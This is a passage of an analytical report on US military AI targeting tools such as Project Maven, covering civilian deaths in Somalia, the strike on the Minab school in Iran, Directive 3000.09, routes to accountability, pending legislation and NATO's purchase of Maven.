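Such a trial is feasible. Each group would need to review about 200 wrong targets for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share caught from 80% to 90%. If 5% of the files were wrong, each group would have to review 4,000 files, which 20 reviewers could finish in about twelve eight-hour shifts at 29 minutes per file. In practice the trial would need to be somewhat larger, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Since a group could catch every wrong target by rejecting everything, the organizers should also count the valid targets that staff reject.

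Combat records could then show whether the result holds in a war. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. But a comparison of real campaigns has to account for changes in the enemy, the terrain and the rules for strikes, and it requires a record of when staff used AI. According to Tech Policy Press, when pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

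## What strikes in Somalia and Iran show

Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in war, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Its records cover the years before and after the military brought Maven there. In a November 2026 investigation published with The Intercept, Shabibi used these records to see whether early AI had made strikes safer for civilians.

### Somalia before and after Maven

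According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, the military introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, at the airbase where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The table shows the results as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike added.

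| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 extra deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to both, since one of its aims was to find more targets.

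The rise in harm per strike is less certain than the rise in strikes. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. With numbers this small, a gap between the rates at least this large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the risk to civilians had not changed.

The death counts are also uncertain. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of only 91 for the whole campaign. That page counts only incidents that US forces had confirmed or that at least two credible sources had reported. The November comparison may include weaker reports, or Airwars may have revised its records since. The military's own count is little help because the military had confirmed just five civilian deaths.

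Looser rules for strikes could explain much of the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules would probably increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each, which is the pattern in the table.

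Later counts also suggest that the number of strikes depends on policy. Common Dreams reports 63 US strikes in Somalia in 2019, but 51 in the four years of the Biden presidency. The department was expanding Maven during those four years, so having the software does not necessarily lead to more strikes.

Airwars could test this further with its existing records, because the looser rules applied without Maven from April to November 2017. If strikes and civilian harm had already jumped in those months, the rules probably explain most of the change. A list of the strikes that used AI would be better evidence, but Shabibi writes that even the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. The department may have no record to release for some strikes, since it could not say whether anyone had used AI in the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

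The Somalia comparison therefore cannot show that Maven harmed civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) points out that it also does not support the claim that Maven protected them. Palantir told the investigators that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If Maven made each strike safer, the looser rules or other changes must have cancelled out the benefit.

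One strike in Syria shows more clearly how the software could contribute to a death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

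Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, so this would count as a success in an accuracy test. But if Barakat's account is right, the three men would not have been targeted had Maven missed the vehicle. An accuracy test would not cover whether the people inside were a threat, which the commander had to judge during a raid.

### What AI did in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry's total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, comes from Pentagon data. The total leaves out the attacks that the administration renewed in July, according to The Intercept (2026).

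Figures on AI's role come mostly from the press. The commentator Hudson writes that there were 13,500 strikes and that Maven "supported almost all" of them. That may well be true, but it is little help in judging AI's role, because Maven counts as supporting a strike even if it only shows the pilot's commander where friendly aircraft are. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

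This second figure nearly matches the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day. Taken literally, it would mean that Claude suggested nearly all of them, though not necessarily that it found them. The military had chosen many targets long before, and in July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter about the "preselected lists of targets" that forces used in the initial strikes. A model can suggest a target from such a list by ranking it or assigning it a time. Some accounts may also have confused the number of suggestions with the number of strikes.

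Officials have said less, apart from Michael's claim that staff develop target lists "independent of AI". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Neither account rules out that commanders used Maven and Claude to rank targets. Together they suggest that on the first day AI did more to organize and speed up strikes on known sites than to discover new ones. AI may have found a larger share of the targets later, once forces had hit the fixed sites and were looking for mobile launchers.

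### How the school became a target

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy base, and its building had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives narrower dates, with a wall in place since 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016.

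There were other public signs that the site was a school. Reuters found that the school had a website with dozens of photographs of the children, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A local business directory listed the school, and its coloured walls were visible from space by 2018.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

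The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. Its age cannot fully explain the error, because a picture from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the coloured paint. The analyst noticed the changes that same year. Either the reviewers did not examine the image closely, or they checked that the building was still there but not what it was used for.

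Accounts differ about how the database entry classified the building. Most say it was still listed as part of the base, but Newser, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the military had categorized it as a factory and may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Analysts would need to look at the building again to catch an outdated label, and check that the coordinates match the description to catch a mix-up between two buildings.

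Two people briefed on the inquiry told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The target-development platform had alerted staff that old intelligence needed to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, according to KEYT.

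It is unclear whether that platform was Maven. If it was, Maven's clearest known role in the strike was issuing a warning that people bypassed. No published account shows that an AI model first proposed the school as a target.

People also had several chances to catch the mistake. Former military leaders told Semafor that Central Command has built its target list over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize it. For a deliberate target like the Minab base, reviewers would have looked again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. This is the normal procedure, not proof that anyone followed it for this building. A reviewer who followed it but relied on the same database entry would have missed the error.

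### The strike and its death toll

Saturday, 28 February, was the first day of the Iranian school week. When news of the war arrived, school staff began calling parents to collect their children. One mother told reporters that the school called her at 11:08 a.m. The first missile hit between about 11:16 and 11:20, according to witness accounts collected by Airwars (2026). Teachers had moved some children into the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that room soon afterwards. Some accounts mention a third, which probably landed close by, according to Just Security.

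Weapons specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. No country in the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks. Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have some, but no American official has offered evidence for this.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as KSL reported | At least 182 | At least 168 |
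| Iran's ambassador to the UN | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |
| US military | None conceded | None conceded |

The ambassador's figure appears in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed, so it was probably misreported as the number of children. The 156 deaths on the prosecutor's list include a six-month-old fetus, 26 teachers and seven parents.

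Airwars found independent sources for 152 of those 156 deaths, and later added others. Its list includes some nearly identical names, such as two spellings of Amirali Jadavi, so its minimum count could be slightly too high. The Iranian government had an interest in a high death toll, but its own prosecutor lowered the official figure.

### An inquiry without a published result

The Associated Press reported in July, citing an American official, that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to people briefed on it. Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads Central Command, then ordered a fuller investigation under a general from outside the command.

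Cooper told Congress on 19 May that this inquiry was nearly finished. But according to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general had already submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had kept it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a formal demand for the findings on 13 July. When Airwars last updated its record, on 8 October, the official American position was still "under investigation".

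A general from outside the command under investigation can investigate independently, but if that command controls the report and keeps it secret, nobody else can learn from it. Parts of the report may reveal how the United States collects intelligence, though the military could remove those parts and still disclose when someone last checked the entry.

Cooper's testimony in May also raises doubts about how the command reviews its own strikes. Asked about 39 reported incidents of harm to civilians in Iran, Cooper said that the command's staff had looked into all of them over a weekend and that only Minab matched an American strike. A weekend is very little time for 39 investigations, although staff can quickly compare places and dates with a strike log. Cooper also described the school as "an active IRGC base", more than ten years after the wall went up.

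### Database, haste, staff cuts or AI

The evidence is strongest for the outdated database. Reports based on different sources agree that it was out of date, and satellite images confirm that the building had changed. The New York Times reported that the error did not surprise current and former officials, so they may have known of similar problems elsewhere in the database. But the outdated entry alone does not explain the strike, because people knew that entries went out of date and the platform had alerts for that reason.

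Based on CNN's reporting, haste is the next most likely contributor. If checking a target against a recent image takes half an hour, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in just over three working days. Even at four hours per target, they would need only 25 working days. The United States chose when to attack, and many of the first day's targets were on lists it had prepared in advance, so "expediency" is a weak reason for skipping these checks. It is a better reason later in a campaign, when a target may move within an hour.

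The effect of the cuts to civilian-protection staff is harder to assess. Central Command reduced its team for this work from ten people to one during 2025, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths. The database had been wrong for about nine years before the cuts, and the larger team evidently had not corrected it. Still, a team of ten might have objected when commanders bypassed the warnings, while one person could hardly do so for a thousand targets.

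Of the possible explanations, reliance on AI has the least direct evidence. The military had listed the building before Maven existed in its present form, and a Tomahawk can hit fixed coordinates without a language model. It is more plausible that AI contributed indirectly. If software lets a command organize 1,000 strikes in a day, commanders need 1,000 approved targets to use that capacity, and reusing old entries is the quickest way to get them. On this account, the AI worked as intended, but no one had expanded target checking to keep up with the number of strikes.

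Several of these causes probably combined, and removing any one might have saved the school. The department's existing records could show how much each contributed, because each would leave a different pattern of mistakes across the campaign.

| Explanation | Where wrong targets should be most common | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated database | Sites listed years before the war | Dates and contents of each change to an entry |
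| Haste | Targets approved despite a warning | Log of the warnings and of who bypassed them |
| Staff cuts | Sites that the former team used to check | The team's past work and who took it over |
| Reliance on AI | Targets that software proposed or ranked highly | Maven's record of suggestions and of users' responses |

Minab fits the first two patterns, but one strike cannot establish how common the problem was, and it is the only one Cooper accepts as American. The log of warnings would probably be the most revealing record. If commanders bypassed warnings on half of the first day's targets, the fault lay in how they ran the opening of the war, but if they did so on five, it matters much more who made those five decisions and why.

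### Which test would have caught the error

Testing Maven's computer vision more thoroughly would probably not have saved the school. Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. But even a perfect detector would still have reported the building at those coordinates. The building's label came from a database, which the department's manual on testing AI covers only if testers examine it as part of a complete system.

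A simple test of how data moves between systems would have been more useful. Testers could enter a correction in the tool that the analyst used in 2019 and check whether it appears in the target database. In Minab's case it would not have appeared, even though the tool and the database could each have passed a separate test. Testing the transfer requires no AI expertise and takes perhaps an afternoon, but someone has to be responsible for both systems.

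An audit of the database could have shown how widespread the problem was. If 1% of entries were seriously wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample would probably have missed the school, but the errors it did find might have persuaded commanders that old entries were dangerous and led them to order a check of every target near homes or schools.

The most realistic test would have been an exercise under wartime pressure. Organizers could have added some sites that had become schools or clinics to an old target list, then asked a headquarters to approve 1,000 targets by a deadline. The software reportedly produced the right warning in the Minab case, so it would have passed a test of the software alone. Only an exercise that included the commanders could have shown that they would bypass the warning. The exercise would also need to use the actual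 rules for bypassing warnings, because it matters greatly whether an officer can dismiss 500 alerts at once or must give a reason for each.

### Changes since the strike

The department has responded partly with more automation. The Intercept reported in July that the department was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments at its centre for preventing civilian casualties, while cutting the centre's staff and scrapping a database of civilian harm. According to Zhang, the remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike.

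AI could help catch the kind of error that led to the Minab strike. A program could compare every target with recent satellite images, school websites and business directories, and flag any site whose use appears to have changed. In this case, there was plenty of evidence for it to find. Some flags would be wrong, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school, but a wrong flag would only require a person to look again. The sources have to be separate from the target database, because an assistant that summarizes the existing entry would repeat that the site was a naval base.

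More flags would also mean more warnings for commanders to bypass. A firmer rule would block approval of any target whose last check is older than a set limit until an analyst has looked at a new image. Exceptions would be allowed only for urgent threats and would require a named officer's signature. This rule would slow the first day of a war slightly if staff had kept the target list up to date, and a great deal if they had not.

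The department may also reverse part of the staff cuts. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that the department was considering partly restoring the programme, which all the senior commanders polled in 2025 had wanted to keep. New staff could take over the checks that commanders skipped in February, if they see the target lists before a war starts.

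## Who is accountable when a recommendation is wrong

Whether anyone is held accountable for a strike like the one on the school in Minab depends partly on which rules apply to the software that helped prepare it. The department's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons and does not cover most decision-support software. For that software, accountability depends on the general law of war and on investigators, all of whom have limited powers.

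### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public text, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On the plainest reading, a program that ranks targets on a screen is not a weapon system, so it is exempt.

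The glossary makes this less certain. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but it may use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritize them and time the shot. Much of what Maven does fits that description. However, the definition covers only weapon systems, so Maven would have to be part of one to qualify. The department's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon plus the related equipment it needs to work. If a missile battery depends on Maven to receive its targets, a lawyer could argue that the software is part of the battery. The argument is much weaker when Maven sends an order to a pilot whose aircraft works without Maven.

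| How lawyers classify the system | Human-judgment standard | Realistic testing under the directive | Legal review under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions such as defending a ship against missiles |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software outside any weapon system | No | No | No | No |

Classifying Maven as semi-autonomous would not send it to senior review, but it would bring other requirements. The directive requires realistic operational testing of semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department bought them or whether they are on the oversight list. Their data sources must be open to audit, and the services must certify that operators have been trained. Maven had no formalized training when it went into the war with Iran.

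Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael is one of the three officials who can stop a weapon at the first stage, and Hegseth has also told him to remove barriers to AI.

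The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. Outsiders cannot easily find out how strict the reviews are; the department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", require a person to approve every target or set a minimum time for a decision. The vagueness is meant to let the standard cover both a crew with seconds to defend a ship against missiles and planners who may have weeks to prepare a deliberate strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal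 and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

If an officer approves a list of 200 buildings with a single tap, the directive treats the weapons that hit them as semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected each building as an individual target. If the officer instead tells a weapon to attack any launcher it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count a general type of target as an operator's selection. Yet the officer may have thought much harder about the valley than about the 200 buildings. Classifying weapons by who selects the target is useful for missiles, but it is a poor guide to how carefully anyone checked a list of targets.

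### The overdue revision

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. Memorandum 11 gave the Secretary until 3 September to issue a new version and requires a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update.

The revision could bring decision support into the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that AI software linking detection to attack is itself a weapon system and that the department should change its definitions to match. Just Security favours a smaller update that would tighten the existing categories, which people often confuse. The CSIS approach would close the gap in the table, but an overly broad definition could also cover a logistics tool that shares Maven's map. A narrower test would be whether a system nominates targets, ranks them or pairs them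 with weapons, whatever else it does.

The White House also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, due on the same date. That policy could cover Maven even if Maven is not classed as a weapon. It is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", which allows wide discretion. A classified annex will deal with sensitive matters, and the public will not be able to tell whether an officer has broken the rules in it.

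### Legal reviews of new weapons

Before the department buys or modifies a weapon, its lawyers must review whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Under Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons that need senior review go through a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding.

These reviews also depend on the word "weapon". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States never joined, is broader. It obliges its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a new way of choosing targets might count as a method.

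Extending the current reviews to Maven would probably achieve little by itself. A reviewer mainly asks whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether forces can aim it at a military target and whether a specific rule prohibits it. Software that proposes targets would nearly always pass, since its lawfulness depends on how people use it. To be useful, the review would have to cover the system's error rate in the expected conditions, how long people will have to check each proposed target and what evidence they will see. Lawyers would need test results to assess this. They would also have to decide which updates count as a modification, because a full review of every new language model would soon become a formality.

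### What a reasonable commander should have known

The law of war applies to every strike, regardless of what software helped prepare it, and its duties fall on people. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and other military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is military. The United States accepts these basic duties, although it is not a party to the treaty that sets them out in most detail.

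An honest mistake does not automatically break these rules. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. But commanders cannot avoid responsibility by not seeking information, because the duty of precaution includes what they could feasibly have obtained. Under a 2023 revision to the department's Law of War Manual, they must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

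Reliance on software can help or hurt a commander's defense. An officer who trusts a detector in conditions like those in which it passed realistic tests is acting much like a pilot who trusts an altimeter. Using a detector known to be untested is harder to defend. Bypassing an alert that the intelligence is out of date is worse still, because the alert was information available at the time. Better software also makes more precautions feasible. A commander can no longer say there was no time to check a target if a program can compare it with last week's satellite image in ten seconds.

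A commander may not know that the Barrier Removal Board has waived a tool's test. Relying on the tool in good faith could then be reasonable, and most of the fault would lie with the officials who waived the test. The law of targeting barely covers those officials.

Uncertainty about a target also affects the estimate of civilian casualties. Let *q* be the chance that the label on a building is wrong, *R* the expected civilian deaths if the label is right, and *W* the expected deaths if it is wrong. Then

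expected civilian deaths = (1 − *q*) × *R* + *q* × *W*

Suppose staff expect a strike on a building to kill two civilians if it is a barracks, but there is a 5% chance that it is a school, where 150 people would die. The expected number of deaths is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 150, or 9.4, while an estimate that assumes the building is a barracks gives two. A commander must first resolve the doubt as far as is feasible and cannot treat the building as 95% of a military target, so the higher figure does not settle whether the strike is lawful. The law sets no percentage at which a commander is certain enough, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt it permits.

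Large numbers of strikes raise a harder problem. A commander who approves 1,000 targets, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, may have good grounds for every approval and still know that about ten will be wrong. The law mainly assesses attacks one at a time, but the duty of precaution is the best basis for objecting to the process as a whole, especially if a feasible extra check would have removed half of those ten. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, also looks ahead, arguing that the law requires the military to learn from the Minab strike and reform to prevent the next failure.

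### One mistaken strike, five routes

Suppose a language model in a targeting platform ranks a clinic as an important command post because of an old report. An analyst confirms the label within a minute, a military lawyer raises no objection, and a commander approves the strike.

The first response is usually a command investigation, in which a commander appoints an officer to establish what happened, with authority to question staff and see classified data. The findings may lead to retraining, a reprimand or removal from command. They may also lead to no action or stay unpublished, because senior commanders decide whether to accept and publish them, as the long wait for the Minab findings shows. After American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges.

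A prosecution under **military justice** must prove that a particular person acted with a particular state of mind. Negligence can be enough for dereliction of duty, but a charge of deliberately attacking civilians requires intent. In the clinic case, the analyst trusted the software, the lawyer trusted the analyst and the commander trusted both, so each can say they followed normal procedure. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It does not help much here because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The case would be much stronger if the commander had bypassed a warning, since that is one person's recorded choice.

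The Defense Department and each service have an inspector general, who can investigate whether the fault behind one strike affected others. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and the department disciplined nobody. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot punish anyone, and secrecy may keep their findings from the public, as it has with the evaluation of Maven.

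Congress can summon officials, withhold funding and change the law. It can also scrutinize the senior people who set the pace of a campaign, whom a command investigation is unlikely to blame. But it cannot discipline an officer, and it relies on the department for the facts. Members who do not know how the military uses AI will struggle to identify which logs to request.

The fifth route is a claim against the **supplier**, which is very unlikely to succeed for the clinic's patients. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. That defence may not fit a general-purpose language model well, because nobody specified its answers precisely. But American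 courts have also blocked some claims against contractors because the harm arose from combat. The department could demand a repair or end the contract, but a supplier can reasonably reply that the customer chose the task and approved the target. The "any lawful use" terms strengthen that reply because they give suppliers less say over how the military uses their models.

Survivors may receive a condolence payment, which does not admit legal fault.

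Memorandum 11 leaves accountability for AI with the chain of command and not with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment. The memorandum's accountability pillar covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Commanders must answer for those obligations "at every level of command", but the pillar contains nothing specific about a wrong target.

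### The records each route needs

| Route | Records needed from the software |
|---|---|
| Command investigation | What each person saw, when they saw it and which sources they opened |
| Military justice | A tamper-resistant log of who approved the target and who bypassed a warning |
| Inspector general | The same records for every strike, including the targets that staff rejected |
| Congress | Totals for proposals, rejections, bypassed warnings and confirmed errors |
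| Claim against the supplier | The model version, its specifications and the faults the supplier had reported |

A language model may not give the same answer twice, so the system has to save the original answer, the exact question, the documents supplied with it and the version of the model for investigators. Asking the model afterwards why it ranked the clinic so highly cannot replace these records, because its explanation may not match what produced the ranking.

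A log can also mislead if it records only that an analyst clicked "confirm", because the analyst looks solely responsible even if they had 60 seconds and no second source. Recording the time available and the size of the queue would show whether the fault lay with the analyst or with whoever set the pace. Staff may dislike the monitoring, and an enemy could use stolen logs, but the department already protects target files that are just as sensitive.

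### The civilian-harm programme

Investigations look for what went wrong in a single strike, while the department's civilian-harm programme was meant to find patterns across many strikes and prevent the next mistake. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin launched it with an action plan in August 2022, after the Kabul strike and press investigations into earlier civilian deaths. The plan created a central Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, placed specialists in the commands and called for better data on past incidents. It also aimed to reduce how often targets were misidentified, partly by having people challenge the assumptions behind a strike. This made the programme one of the few safeguards designed for the kind of mistake that a decision-support system can pass on to its users.

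The programme lost most of its influence under Hegseth, when the department cut Central Command's team to one person and shrank the centre. Hegseth gave general reasons. In a September 2025 speech to senior officers, he promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" and called for "maximum lethality". On this view, extra reviewers slow down commanders who already have lawyers and a legal duty to protect civilians.

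A military lawyer assesses a strike on the facts in the file, while the specialists were supposed to question those facts. The argument does have some merit, since a specialist who only repeats the lawyer's work adds little but delay. All the senior commanders polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme, so the people it supposedly held back did not see it as much of a burden. Congress has written the centre into law, so the department can shrink it but cannot abolish it without new legislation. The law does not guarantee enough staff to examine 1,000 targets, and section 904 shows how hard it is for Congress to protect an office's capacity just by ordering the Secretary to fund it.

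### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The 2026 defence act, passed in December 2025, did not set a rule for AI targeting. Its section 1533 requires the framework for assessing AI models described earlier. Section 1061, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary to notify Congress of waivers under the weapons directive. Congress will therefore learn when the department skips a senior review of an autonomous weapon. It will learn nothing about Maven from these notices, because the directive does not cover Maven and so no waiver is needed.

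The Senate's draft of the 2027 act goes much further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Armed Services Committee approved text on both autonomous weapons and military AI. The text would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific requirements. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

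For decision support, the records and the repository are probably the most valuable parts. Investigators of the clinic strike would have the data behind the ranking, and other commands could learn from a target that staff rejected just in time. The word "logic" will be hard to apply to language models, which have no written set of rules to store. The text will also help less if its final definitions exclude software that only recommends.

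According to Liang, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee would also make the operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With more duties and a third of the money, the office would be able to perform few of its checks properly.

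Much of the committee's text came from a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Senator Mark Kelly's provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own bills.

| Measure | Main effect | Latest known status |
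|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Law |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Framework for assessing AI models | Law, with the framework due by June 2027 |
| 2027 act, Senate text | Human judgment, records, testing and an incident repository | Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026 |
| 2027 act, House text | An updated directive, with more discretion for the department | House passed its bill in July 2026 |
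| Coons–Reed bill | Basis of the Senate text | Largely included in the Senate draft |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Human responsibility for force | Substantial parts included in the Senate draft |
| Gillibrand bill | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced on 2 June 2026; ban not in the Senate draft |
| House bill on target verification | Non-AI source for AI-generated targets | Introduced in July 2026 |

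The Senate draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would require the department to study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. The study could matter for accountability too, because an analyst who can no longer identify a launcher unaided is poorly placed to catch the software's mistakes.

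The House passed its version of the whole defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but the two chambers still have to agree on one text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, so the Senate's rules were not yet law. The House would leave most of the detail to the department, which could then waive or rewrite it, whereas the department could waive the Senate's requirements only if Congress allowed it.

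### The American and Chinese statements

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

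The two formulas differ because a person who approves a list of 200 buildings with one tap is involved in the decision but may not control it in any useful sense. Neither formula covers how long a person must have, what evidence they must see or who answers for a mistake. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. A nuclear launch is a single, rare decision that leaders can reserve for themselves. Conventional targeting involves thousands of smaller decisions, and neither government could verify how much thought the other's officers gave to each one.

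## How allied militaries field and test these systems

Like the United States, Britain, France, Israel and NATO give their headquarters software that helps find and rank targets. NATO and Britain buy some of theirs from Palantir, the maker of Maven, while France and Israel have built more of their own. None of the four has a close counterpart to the American operational test office, which by law reports its findings to Congress.

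### NATO's version of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought it for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. The process took six months from outlining the requirement to completing the purchase, and NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* calls it one of the quickest purchases in NATO's history. NATO did not disclose the price.

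NATO saved time by dealing with a single supplier. The explanation, Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, was that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". That is good evidence that the software runs and that headquarters want it, but weaker evidence that it identifies targets correctly, since some of the nine may have used it mainly as a shared map.

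NATO took longer to put Maven to work than to buy it. It expected to start using the software within 30 days of announcing the purchase in April 2025. But Maven did not reach initial operating capability, the stage at which a first version is ready for real work, until 2026, at least nine months after the contract. Once the software was running at two headquarters, Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

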